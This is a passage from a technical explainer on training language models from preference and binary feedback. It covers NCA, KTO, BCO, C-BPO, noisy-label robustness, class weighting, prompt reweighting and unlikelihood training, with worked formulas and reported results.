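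P(optimal model wrote y) = π_opt / (π_opt + π_ref) = σ( log(π_opt / π_ref) )

so the right score is exactly the implied reward under the optimal model. A score of zero means that both models are equally likely to write the answer, and the classifier needs no shift.

Nobody can sample from the optimal model in advance, so NCA imitates it by weighting answers according to their rewards. For K answers to one prompt with rewards R_1 to R_K, the loss is

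NCA loss = −Σ [ w_i · log σ(s_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−s_i) ]

w_i = e^(R_i/α) / Σ e^(R_j/α)

where α controls how strongly the weights favour the best answers. The first term pushes each answer up according to its weight, and the second pushes all of them down equally. Setting the derivative to zero shows where the two forces balance:

s_i = log(K · w_i) = R_i/α − log( average of e^(R_j/α) )

The last term is an estimate of the prompt offset, divided by α. With α = 1, four answers rated 8, 7, 5 and 4 have targets of 1.02, 0.02, −1.98 and −2.98. Lowering all four ratings by three points would not change the targets.

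NCA therefore controls the absolute likelihood of each answer. Chen and colleagues point out that under DPO, the preferred answer can become less likely as long as the other answer's likelihood falls faster. In the paired version of NCA, the loss rises if the preferred answer's reward falls below its target of log 2 = 0.69 (6.9 nats at β = 0.1), but the other answer's reward has no lower limit.

The baseline again comes from comparing answers to the same prompt. With only one answer per prompt, w is 1 whatever the reward, the target is zero and the model learns nothing. The theoretical guarantee also uses the implied reward as the score, so it applies exactly to the practical loss only when β is 1.

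Chen and colleagues trained models on UltraInteract, a paired dataset for reasoning, and averaged their scores on eight tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 24.5 before this training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. A larger Mixtral-8×7B model scored 56.3 before, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. As predicted, the likelihood of the preferred answers fell under DPO and rose under NCA.

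Most of the smaller model's gain came from two tests of elementary word problems. The larger model gained only 1.6 points, but it had already gone through SFT on UltraInteract's preferred answers, and the smaller one had not. NCA may therefore help partly in the same way as SFT, by making correct answers more likely. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and programming, where the preferred answer is often just the correct one, and suggest that DPO may suit general instructions better.

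### When the bad labels are only presumed

BCO and KTO both assume that somebody judged each undesirable answer to be bad, but many records contain only positive signs. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user copying an answer, which requires liking it and taking the trouble to copy it. If users like 60% of answers and copy a tenth of those, 94% of answers go uncopied, and users liked more than half of these. Labelling every uncopied answer undesirable would train the model against many good ones.

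The same problem arises in personalization. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to write like a particular user. They treat the user's past texts as desirable answers and other people's texts as implicit negatives, so the baseline is how everyone else writes. But another journalist's headline is mostly a good headline and differs from the target user's style in only some features, so training against it also suppresses what the two writers have in common.

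Their method, C-BPO, borrows a correction from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of statistics for data with some known positives and a remainder of unknown status. Suppose a share ρ of the unlabelled examples is really positive. The average loss from calling all unlabelled examples negative is then a mixture:

L_unlabelled = ρ · L_positive + (1 − ρ) · L_negative

where each L is the average loss from calling that group negative. The known positives provide an estimate of L_positive, so one can solve for the part that no one observes:

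L_negative = ( L_unlabelled − ρ · L_positive ) / (1 − ρ)

If the average loss for classifying texts as negative is 0.9 for other users' texts and 1.5 for the target user's texts, and ρ is 0.3, the corrected loss is (0.9 − 0.3 × 1.5)/0.7 ≈ 0.64.

C-BPO puts BCO's loss into this formula:

C-BPO loss = average over the user's texts of −log σ(s − δ) + max( 0, L_others − ρ · L_user ) / (1 − ρ)

L_others is the average of −log σ(δ − s) over other people's texts, and L_user is the same average over the user's own. L_user has no upper limit, so without the maximum with zero, the model could keep lowering the total by raising the scores of the user's texts.

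To estimate ρ (written α in the paper), Ma and colleagues train a small classifier to distinguish the user's texts from other people's. They divide its average output on other people's texts by its average output on held-out texts from the user. Averages of 0.24 and 0.8 would give ρ = 0.3.

The statistical argument doesn't apply literally, because the target user wrote none of the other texts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and treat ρ as a measure of shared features. The correction adds an extra upward push on the user's own texts to the gradient. This protects shared features only to the extent that the push carries over to them, so the formula is better understood as a motivated adjustment than as an unbiased estimate.

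The experiments tested the method on five writing tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with what the user wrote. The first row is SFT on the user's own history, and CoPE is a DPO-based method that constructs its own negative examples.

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on user's history | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
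| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CoPE | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

By this measure, KTO and BCO did worse than SFT on every task, so training on uncorrected negatives hurt more than it helped. C-BPO scored highest on all five tasks, though CoPE narrowly beat it on Reddit posts under ROUGE-L, which rewards longer matching sequences. C-BPO's leads over CoPE are at most 0.02, and word overlap measures how closely a model imitates a user, not whether the user would like the result.

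Further tests support the explanation about overlap. When Ma and colleagues took negatives from the people most similar to the target user, KTO and BCO did much worse, and C-BPO needed a larger ρ. C-BPO helped most when the other users were very different from the target user.

C-BPO also keeps separate moving averages for the two groups when computing δ. Ma and colleagues say that BCO's baseline drifts towards the larger group, although the formula they quote for it gives both groups equal weight. Separate averages did help. Without them, C-BPO fell below SFT when there were one and a half times as many negatives as positives and little user history. Even with them, the extra negatives reduced performance when less than about half of the user's history was available. The method also requires access to other people's raw texts, which Ma and colleagues list as a privacy risk. It therefore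 can't be used where personal data has to stay on the user's device.

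## Noisy and contradictory labels

C-BPO needs an estimate of how many presumed negatives are really positive, which is usually unavailable for ratings that people gave on purpose. Some labels that look wrong are mistakes, and others reflect honest disagreement about what a good answer is. The training program has only the label and the model's own score for the answer, and KTO and cross-entropy respond very differently when the two conflict.

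### When the model contradicts the label

The table gives the gradient weight of a desirable answer under each loss at β = 0.1, using the same baseline for both.

| Implied reward minus baseline | KTO weight | Cross-entropy weight |
|---|---|---|
| +30 nats | 0.0045 | 0.0047 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| −10 nats | 0.020 | 0.073 |
| −30 nats | 0.0045 | 0.095 |
| −62 nats | 0.0002 | 0.100 |

The last row is the answer from the earlier worked example, with r = −60 and z0 = 2. The two losses are nearly equal once the model has learned the label, but they differ widely when its score strongly contradicts the label.

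Suppose a user accidentally approves a gibberish answer that has a very low reward. Cross-entropy gives this example close to the maximum weight, so it pulls the model away from what the correct labels taught, whereas under KTO it has almost no effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that real feedback is noisy enough to make ignoring such examples useful, because an answer labeled desirable that has a very low reward may be mislabeled.

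But the answer could also be right. For example, a correct solution to a mathematics problem might use a shortcut that mostly appears in wrong solutions in the dataset. Training on the wrong solutions also lowers the probability of the correct one. Once that probability is far enough below the baseline, the good label can no longer raise it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may skip examples that are hard to learn but necessary, and so underfit complex data. Ma and colleagues credit BCO's cross-entropy with keeping gradients informative across examples, but those examples include mislabelled ones.

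Lowering β to 0.01 raises the KTO weight of the answer at −62 nats from 0.0002 to 0.0023, which is 91% of the maximum at that setting. The correct solution then has more influence on training, but the gibberish gains just as much. No value of β can separate hard examples from mislabeled ones, because the loss depends only on the label and the distance from the baseline.

KTO's protection against wrong labels also takes time to develop. Every implied reward is zero at the first step, so a wrong label starts with the maximum weight. It loses influence only if correct labels on similar answers move the model against it faster than it moves the model in its favour. Short answers probably get less protection than long ones, because their total log-probability usually changes less.

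### Random errors in theory

There is a second argument for KTO's robustness, and it doesn't require wrong labels to look extreme. With both class weights at 1, an answer's loss under a good label and its loss under a bad label always add up to 1. Let L be the loss under the correct label, and suppose each label flips with probability ε. The average loss is then

(1 − ε) · L + ε · (1 − L) = (1 − 2ε) · L + ε

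With 20% of labels flipped, the average loss is 0.6L + 0.2. The errors shrink the average gradient by 40%, but any change that lowers L still lowers the average loss.

Cross-entropy doesn't have this property. Its losses for a good label and a bad label on the same answer add up to 1.39 at a score of zero and to 6.2 at a score of 6.2, so flipped labels penalize confident scores. If an answer is always good but 20% of its labels are wrong, cross-entropy is lowest at a score of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. With clean labels, it keeps falling as the score rises.

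*On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* applies losses that are symmetric in the same way as KTO's to paired data. It proves that training with these losses on noisy labels still produces a reward that ranks answers correctly, which is enough for the model to improve.

Pairs have an advantage over single labels when noise affects one label more than the other. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on a noise-tolerant paired method, points out that swapping the two answers in a pair also swaps the correct label. Uneven noise is therefore equivalent to noise that affects both labels equally. This doesn't apply to single answers, which have nothing to swap with. If users wrongly approve 30% of bad answers and wrongly reject 5% of good ones, KTO's average push falls to 40% of its normal strength for bad answers and 90% for good ones. Both pushes still have the right direction, but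 the errors have unintentionally changed the balance between the classes.

DPO needs an explicit correction for flipped labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives one, called Robust DPO:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) · loss as labelled − ε · loss with the label flipped ] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is known, this cancels the contribution of flipped labels on average. According to the guide, most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%. Applying the same formula to KTO's loss with equal class weights only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so in theory KTO can be used without knowing the error rate.

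Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, set a stricter standard, that even severe label noise should leave the final model unchanged. They claim to prove that no existing alignment method meets it, and propose a paired loss, Hölder-DPO, that does. KTO's fading weight helps only with extreme cases, since an answer 10 nats on the wrong side of the baseline still has about four fifths of the maximum weight. Fujisawa and colleagues also used their method to check widely used datasets for wrong labels and found substantial noise. Removing the suspect labels improved several training methods, so cleaning the data is an alternative to changing the loss.

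### Tests with flipped labels

Experiments confirm that flipped labels harm DPO, although a small share may do little damage. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO's win rate on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 58.7% with clean labels to 56.2% with 10% of the pairs flipped, 47.6% with 20% and 42.1% with 30%. The paper's own method gives less weight to uncertain pairs, and its win rate fell more slowly, from 62.8% to 51.3%.

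*PLC-DPO* (2026) compares several noise-resistant methods with plain DPO, using the model Qwen2.5-7B and two preference datasets. The PLC-DPO method corrects labels more strongly as they become less trustworthy. The table gives each method's average win rate, in percent, against DPO trained on the same data, so 50 means no advantage.

| Method | Nectar, clean | Nectar, 30% flipped | ORPO-mix, clean | ORPO-mix, 30% flipped |
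|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | 48.3 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 41.5 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 69.5 |

Robust DPO did no better than plain DPO even at 30% noise, so a correction that is exact in theory doesn't guarantee a better model. ROPO gained a lot on noisy data but did much worse than DPO on clean Nectar data. Its defence against wrong labels may also discard useful ones, although there was no such drop on ORPO-mix.

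Real errors are often less random than these flips. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also covers noise that depends on length, where the flipped labels favour shorter answers. Its method reduces the weight of pairs whose ranking is fragile, and it outperformed other noise-resistant methods under both kinds of noise. Consistent errors could be especially troublesome for KTO. If the model learns the bias towards short answers, the wrong labels match what it has learned, and KTO instead reduces the weight of correct labels that contradict the bias.

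All of these comparisons involve paired methods. The nearest test of KTO is in *SeaPO* (2025), which trains models on answers with deliberately added errors. On the original data, including a version that picked the worse answer at random, DPO's results fluctuated slightly while KTO improved them modestly. With the added errors, DPO gained almost 4 points and KTO did better still. However, this experiment changed the answers, not the labels, and making bad answers clearly worse can make the labels more reliable.

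No study appears to have compared KTO, BCO and DPO directly on the same flipped labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute KTO's strong results on public datasets partly to noise in those datasets, but they didn't test this by varying the amount of noise. Such a test could also check their prediction that DPO does better when preferences are clean enough and KTO does better when they are noisy enough.

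### When raters disagree

The argument about random flips assumes that every answer has a correct label. Suppose instead that 60% of raters sincerely prefer answer a and 40% prefer answer b. According to a theorem in the current text of the KTO paper, DPO can favour the minority's answer in this case.

Let p be the majority's share and u the scaled implied reward of a minus that of b. The average DPO loss is

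−p · log σ(u) − (1 − p) · log σ(−u)

Setting its derivative to zero gives σ(u) = p, so u = log( p/(1 − p) ). Writing the rewards out as probabilities gives

π(a)/π(b) = [ p/(1 − p) ]^(1/β) · π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)

The raters multiply the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on β. If the reference model gives a a probability of 0.1 and b a probability of 0.5, the results for a 60% majority are:

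| β | Factor from the raters | Final odds of a to b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 11.5 |

At β = 1, the optimal DPO model is still more than three times as likely to write b as a. At the common setting of β = 0.1, it is more than 11 times as likely to write a as b. The failure therefore requires a large β, a nearly even split or a reference model heavily skewed towards b. With β = 0.1 and these reference probabilities, it happens only if the majority is smaller than about 54%. With the same β and a 60% majority, the reference model would have to be more than 58 times as likely to write b as a.

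A skew of 58 to 1 is less unusual than it sounds. It is a difference of about 4 nats, and two answers of several hundred tokens can easily differ by more. It is also debatable whether the result is a failure, because DPO's objective penalizes moving away from the reference model, and with a large β this penalty can outweigh a narrow majority.

KTO treats the same votes differently. Splitting each comparison into two single labels gives a a good label 60% of the time. With both class weights at 1 and u_a = β(r(a) − z0), the average loss for a is

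0.6 · [ 1 − σ(u_a) ] + 0.4 · σ(u_a) = 0.6 − 0.2 · σ(u_a)

The loss for a keeps falling as the reward of a rises, and the loss for b, which is 0.4 + 0.2 · σ(u_b), keeps falling as the reward of b drops. The optimal KTO model therefore puts all its probability on a, whatever β is and whatever the reference model preferred. A 51% majority leads to the same optimum, although the average gradient is a tenth as large.

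The theorem requires equal class weights. In general, KTO raises an answer's probability only if its share of good labels is above λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). If undesirable examples count twice as much as desirable ones, the threshold is two thirds, and KTO lowers the probability of both answers.

With cross-entropy, the loss for a is lowest when its predicted chance of a good label is 60%, which means a score of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The score for b is −0.41. Unlike KTO's optimum, these scores depend on the size of the majority, and a 90% majority would give 2.20. With β = 1 and no reward shift, a rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and b falls from 0.50 to 0.33, so b remains more likely, as it does under DPO. At β = 0.1, however, the gap of 0.81 between the scores becomes 8.1 nats and multiplies the odds of a over b by about 3,300, so even finite scores can leave the minority's answer with very little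 probability.

The theorem covers only conflicting votes on two answers, so it doesn't support the suggestion by Ethayarajh and colleagues that KTO handles intransitive feedback better. Intransitivity involves at least three answers, as when raters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. If each of these preferences is equally common, every answer gets as many good labels as bad ones. KTO's upward and downward pushes on each answer then cancel, and DPO's loss is lowest when all three implied rewards are equal, so neither method favours any of the answers.

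### The same preferences with different human value

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer another theoretical reason why KTO might outperform DPO. They prove that a prompt offset can change human value without changing preferences, as with the egg and sourdough answers, so fitting preferences well doesn't necessarily maximize human value.

The argument fails if the reference point is the average reward of answers to the same prompt, because the offset then raises an answer's reward and the reference point by the same amount and cancels. The theorem also doesn't show that KTO finds a better model. Both reward functions have the same optimal model, so users would see the same answers.

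Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless use the theorem to help explain why KTO's win rate was 10.8 points higher than DPO's with human judges, but only 5.2 points higher with GPT-4 as the judge. The explanation is weak because the theorem compares two rewards for one optimal model, while the experiment compares answers from two different models.

### Majority rule and fairness

The labels look the same whether the 40% of raters who prefer b made mistakes or belong to a group with different needs. Training that goes entirely with the majority is right if they made mistakes, but it removes the answer that suits them if their needs differ.

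Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that KTO's majority rule conflicts with many theories of fairness, including that of John Rawls, who judged social arrangements largely by how the worst-off fare. They also warn that people's preferences change with the models they use, so deploying KTO-trained models widely could make preferences more alike. The public datasets in their experiments don't represent the wider population, so a majority among the raters may be a minority elsewhere. But they expect cheap good-or-bad labels to make it easier to gather feedback from under-represented groups and to give different users different models.

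DPO preserves a split among raters only under particular conditions. If the reference model assigns both answers equal probability, DPO with β = 1 reproduces the raters' 60/40 split exactly. With β = 0.1, it favours the majority's answer by about 58 to 1, so the usual settings suppress minority preferences in paired training too.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) separates conflicting groups by making the implied reward depend on a stated belief as well as the prompt, and shows how to add this to KTO. Suppose the 60% who prefer a share one belief and the 40% who prefer b share another. Once the belief is part of the input, each group's labels are consistent, and KTO can learn a for the first group and b for the second. This requires information about the beliefs behind the labels, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone doesn't provide.

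## When good and bad labels differ in number or in subject

With equal class weights, KTO makes an answer more likely only if over half of its labels are good. That threshold is too strict when most labels in the dataset are bad. Suppose there are 100 good labels and 1,000 bad ones, so 9% are good. A type of answer that users approve of 30% of the time is far better than average, yet KTO with equal weights makes it less likely.

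Class weights can correct for a difference in the number of good and bad labels, but not for a difference in their subject, as when users praise a model's writing and reject its code.

### The rule for class weights

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. With the proportions reversed and λ_D = 1, λ_U should be between 6.7 and 10. Hugging Face recommends a narrower range for the ratio, from 1:1 to 4:3.

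The lower end of the range has a simple meaning. If λ_D · n_D equals λ_U · n_U, the threshold becomes

λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U) = n_D / (n_D + n_U)

which is the share of good labels in the whole dataset. The class weights therefore act as a baseline of their own. The reference point z0 affects how strongly KTO pushes an answer, while the class weights decide which push wins when similar answers have received both labels. In the example, λ_D = 10 lowers the threshold from 50% to 9%, so the answers with 30% approval become more likely. With λ_D = 15 the threshold is 6%, and even some answers with below-average approval rise.

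The range comes from experiments, and the best value within it varies. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 4:3 worked best on lopsided samples from three datasets of human preferences, whichever label was rarer, and that 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. When they varied λ_D on the balanced UltraFeedback data, the BIG-Bench Hard results also favoured 1:1. There, λ_D = 1.33, which is inside the recommended range, did worse than λ_D = 0.75, which is outside it. A ratio of 1:1 is therefore a sensible starting point, and higher ratios need testing on the task at hand.

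The researchers suggest that the rule favours desirable examples because good answers raise scores on most benchmarks more than bad ones lower them. They suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better for preventing toxicity, where a single toxic reply can do more harm than many dull ones. For example, with 1,000 acceptable answers, 100 toxic ones, λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 15, the ratio is 0.67 and the threshold is 94%, slightly above the dataset's average approval of 91%.

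### Discarding most of the good examples

To test whether KTO benefits from data that started out as pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B after randomly discarding a growing share of the desirable answers and keeping all the undesirable ones. When they discarded 90% of the desirable answers, most undesirable answers no longer had a preferred counterpart. They set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1, which gives a weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable answers of 4:3. The resulting model still outperformed one trained with DPO.

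This is good evidence that KTO can work without paired answers. It is weaker evidence that the discarded answers were unnecessary, because DPO was easy to beat. In the same paper, preference training added almost nothing to SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters. With the full data and no SFT stage, KTO had also beaten DPO on Llama-7B by a significant margin, so it could lose some performance and stay ahead. A comparison with KTO trained on the full data would better show how much the discarded answers helped.

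Later experiments suggest that losing good examples hurts training more than losing bad ones. Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the examples with one label from the Anthropic-HH dataset and trained Pythia-6.9B on the rest. KTO's win rate was 48.33% when 1% of the undesirable answers remained, but only 22.56% when 1% of the desirable answers remained. Their method, PRO, had win rates of 48.87% and 5.57% in the same two cases, and recovered in the second only with a new value of α, its regularizer strength. KTO might likewise do better in the second case with other class weights.

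Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, found a similar asymmetry in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. They trained it with a version of KTO, removing some of the desirable or some of the undesirable examples, and found that the desirable ones helped more. A likely reason is that a bad answer gives the model one output to avoid without showing which output to make more probable, as a good answer does.

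### What class weights can't do

A weight of 10 makes a good example count ten times as much but adds no information. The model still trains on only 100 good answers, and it can raise their probability by learning features specific to those 100.

Heavy weights also make training noisier. Compare 1,000 good examples of weight 1 with 100 good examples of weight 10. Both sets push equally hard on average. If the gradients of single examples vary independently with variance s², the variance of the total push is

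1,000 examples, weight 1: 1,000 · 1² · s² = 1,000 s²

100 examples, weight 10: 100 · 10² · s² = 10,000 s²

The smaller set has ten times the variance, so its typical random error is about 3.2 times as large. Statisticians summarize this loss of precision as an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. For 100 good examples of weight 10 and 1,000 bad ones of weight 1, it is about 364, so the 1,100 weighted examples give an estimate about as precise as 364 equally weighted ones would.

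Jindal and colleagues prove a related result for diffusion language models, which estimate an answer's log-probability by random sampling. Their upper bound on the resulting variance in the loss grows with the square of the largest class weight, so raising that weight from 1 to 13.33 multiplies the bound by 178. The actual variance may rise much less, since the bound treats every example as if it had the largest weight.

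Small batches add to the problem. With one good example per ten bad ones, a random batch of 32 contains 2.9 good examples on average, and 5% of batches contain none. With a batch of 8, 47% contain none. An update from such a batch only lowers the probability of bad answers, and the next good example then raises the probability of its own answer with a weight of 10. Larger batches reduce these swings, and so does spreading the good examples evenly across batches.

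Wrong labels also gain influence when the good label is rare. Suppose 70 answers are good and 1,000 are bad, and users approve 3% of the bad ones by mistake. The dataset then has 100 good labels, 30 of them wrong, and balanced class weights make each of those 30 count about ten times as much as a bad label.

BCO's formula needs no class weights because it averages the loss separately over good and bad examples, then adds the two averages. This has the same effect and the same limits as a weighted ratio of 1:1 in KTO.

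### Different subjects

The discard experiment removed good answers at random, so those that remained still covered the same mix of subjects as the bad ones. Ratings from a deployed product are unlikely to be so tidy. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that is good at writing and poor at coding. Most of its good labels will come from writing prompts and most of its bad labels from coding prompts. With invented numbers, the data might look like this:

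| Subject | Good labels | Bad labels | Weight for each bad label | Bad labels after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 800 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Coding | 200 | 800 | 0.25 | 200 |

There are 1,000 labels of each kind, so weighting the classes to balance them changes nothing. On coding prompts, however, the loss lowers the probability of an answer four times as often as it raises it. Features that almost all coding answers share, such as blocks of code, become less likely even though they also appear in correct solutions. The model can therefore learn to avoid code in general, rather than faulty code, by moving probability to answers unlike those in the data, such as a vague description in words or a refusal.

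The classifier view shows exactly what goes wrong. With unlimited data and no constraint on its scores, BCO's classifier would give an answer the score

s = log [ p_good(x, y) / p_bad(x, y) ]

= log [ p_good(y|x) / p_bad(y|x) ] + log [ p_good(x) / p_bad(x) ]

The first term compares answers to the same prompt, which is what training should learn. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it is another prompt offset. In the example it is +1.39 for writing and −1.39 for coding. At β = 0.1, that is a pull of 13.9 nats on every answer, up for writing and down for coding, whatever the answer's quality. BCO's constant reward shift can't cancel this or any other prompt offset.

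Jung and colleagues remove the second term by multiplying the loss of each bad example by the density ratio

w(x) = p_good(x) / p_bad(x)

This is how common the prompt is among good labels relative to how common it is among bad ones. After reweighting, good and bad labels have equal total weight within each subject, as the last two columns of the table show. An answer's ideal score is then positive only if users approve of it more often than of the average answer to that prompt. The reweighting gives each prompt its own baseline, even if no prompt has two rated answers, because it uses information from similar prompts.

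The method assumes that the two sets of labels differ only in their prompts. If the good labels mostly come from lenient users and the bad ones from strict users, matching the prompts does not remove that difference.

### Estimating the density ratio

Most prompts in a log occur only once, so counting labels doesn't give each prompt's ratio of good to bad. Jung and colleagues train a classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether its label is good. A frozen model with 137 million parameters converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then predicts the label from the embedding. Jung and colleagues combine eight such regressions, each trained on a different split of the data.

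Bayes' rule turns the prediction into the ratio:

p_good(x) = P(good|x) · p(x) / P(good)

p_bad(x) = P(bad|x) · p(x) / P(bad)

w(x) = [ P(good|x) / P(bad|x) ] · [ P(bad) / P(good) ]

The first bracket is the classifier's odds of a good label. The second is the number of bad labels divided by the number of good ones. Jung and colleagues assume the two numbers are equal, so the second bracket is 1 and they use the odds alone as the weight.

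With one good label for every ten bad ones, the second bracket is 10, so the odds alone are ten times too small. If the classifier gives a coding prompt a 5% chance of a good label, the odds are 0.053 and the correct weight is 0.53. The error is easy to notice because correct weights average 1 over the bad examples. Multiplying the odds by n_U/n_D corrects it, as does training the classifier on equal numbers of both labels.

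The harm from this error depends on how the program averages the loss. BCO's formula averages each label separately, so at this ratio the bad examples would lose 90% of their intended weight. If a program averages all examples together, the two effects cancel, because there are ten times as many bad examples and each counts a tenth as much. Setting λ_D to 10 in such a program would correct the imbalance twice.

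### Tests of prompt reweighting

The experiments on reweighting come from the 2024 draft of the BCO paper. Jung and colleagues mention the reward shift but not the reweighting in the abstract they published in 2025, and Ma and colleagues write BCO's loss without reweighting. Anyone using a BCO implementation may therefore want to check whether it includes reweighting.

In the first experiment, Jung and colleagues controlled the mismatch using prompts from two parts of UltraFeedback: ShareGPT, which consists of chatbot conversations, and a part of FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks. They set the share of training examples that came from prompts with both a good and a bad answer. The remaining ShareGPT prompts had only good answers, and the remaining FLAN prompts only bad ones. When the share was 25%, good answers outnumbered bad ones by seven to one on ShareGPT, and the reverse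 was true on FLAN.

They trained StableLM-2-1.6B on these mixtures after SFT on a separate dataset. At the 25% setting, KTO and BCO without reweighting did worse than the SFT model on the FLAN tasks. The full BCO method beat the SFT model at every setting. This fits the theory, because the unweighted losses mostly lower the probability of answers on FLAN.

Another result fits less well. On ShareGPT, reweighting helped most noticeably when a large share of the prompts had both labels. The two sets of prompts are then nearly the same, so the correct weights are close to 1 (1.67 and 0.6 when the share is 75%, for example). Some of the benefit may therefore have another source or be due to chance. The experiment also always used equal numbers of good and bad examples, so it couldn't reveal the error that unequal numbers cause.

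The second experiment was closer to natural feedback. Jung and colleagues split UltraFeedback by the model that wrote each answer, with separate datasets for Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-70B-chat and GPT-3.5. They labeled an answer good if it had the top helpfulness score of 5, and bad otherwise. GPT-3.5's answers had a fairly even mix of labels on conversational prompts but far fewer good ones on FLAN and question-answering tasks, so the mismatch was already in the data.

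Reweighting improved BCO on all three datasets with both base models, StableLM and Mistral-7B. KTO failed to improve StableLM on the two Llama datasets, although it ran at a learning rate well below the one its developers recommend. When StableLM trained on the GPT-3.5 dataset, reweighting raised its win rate against GPT-3.5 by 2.7 points without the reward shift and by 2.4 points with it, more than the shift added in either case. The draft describes the combination as much stronger than either part, but the two gains roughly add up and don't reinforce each other. With one logistic regression in place of eight, the full method's win rate fell from 16.16% to 14.60%, so most of the gain from reweighting depends on a good estimate of the ratio. (The draft's text gives 21.59% and 25.09% for this last comparison, which conflicts with its own table.)

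Splitting answers by score doesn't guarantee equal numbers of good and bad labels. If the numbers differed and the weights weren't corrected, reweighting also changed the total weight of the bad labels. A test that gave every bad label the same weight would separate the effect of that change from the effect of matching subjects.

Jung and colleagues tried two other weights, and the results suggest that exact matching may not be essential. One was the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which is highest when a prompt is equally likely to get either label and falls towards zero when one label is nearly certain. Although entropy isn't a density ratio, weighting by it beat both KTO and unweighted BCO. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to bad labels on prompts where almost every label is bad.

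The other alternative left the bad examples unchanged and weighted the good ones by the inverse ratio, so that their prompts matched those of the bad ones. This gave the best result on the Llama-2-7B-chat data but did worse than no reweighting on the GPT-3.5 data. In the writing and coding example, the inverse ratio concentrates training on coding, whereas the original ratio concentrates it on writing. The better choice presumably depends on which prompts the model will receive in use.

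### Prompts without overlap

Density-ratio reweighting works only where good and bad labels share some subjects. If a subject has only bad labels, p_good(x) is zero, so those labels get zero weight. If a subject has only good labels, there are no bad examples to upweight, and training makes the good answers more likely with nothing to counter it. For example, users liked both egg answers and neither sourdough answer, so reweighting would ignore the sourdough labels and still reward the hasty egg answer.

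Thin overlap is almost as bad. Suppose 990 of 1,000 good labels come from writing and 10 from coding, with the numbers reversed for bad labels. Each of the ten bad writing examples then has a weight of 99, and each bad coding example has a weight of about 0.01. The effective sample size of the 1,000 bad labels is about 10. The weights are also sensitive to small changes in the classifier. Raising its predicted probability that a writing prompt has a good label from 99% to 99.5% doubles the weight. Capping the weights would make training more stable but bring back part of the mismatch.

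The 990 complaints about code now count for only as much as ten, so the model learns least about coding, where it most needs to improve. The inverse ratio doesn't solve this, because it gives each of the ten good coding answers a weight of 99. When good and bad labels overlap so little in subject, it is better to collect more good answers to coding prompts, for example by having programmers write them.

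## Learning only from bad examples

Sometimes every labeled answer is undesirable. A product may have a button for reporting an answer but none for praising it, or a company may need a model to forget private text that it has memorized. Class weights can't help because there are no desirable examples to weight more heavily. Training can still make the bad answers less likely, but it can easily ruin the model when there are no good answers to make more likely.

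### Unlikelihood training

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced an early method for lowering the probability of unwanted text, aiming to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with under 1% in human text.

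Their loss adds a penalty to ordinary next-token prediction. At each position it is

loss = −log p(correct token) − α · Σ log( 1 − p(c) )

where the sum runs over a set of unwanted tokens c, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs only 0.01. The unwanted tokens are simply those that have already appeared in the text, apart from the correct next one, so nobody has to label anything.

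A second version has the model write text and penalizes the tokens in repeated phrases. Welleck and colleagues alternated it with ordinary training for 1,500 updates. In the table, beam search is a decoding method that keeps several candidate continuations at once. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeats, likeliest word | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
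|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

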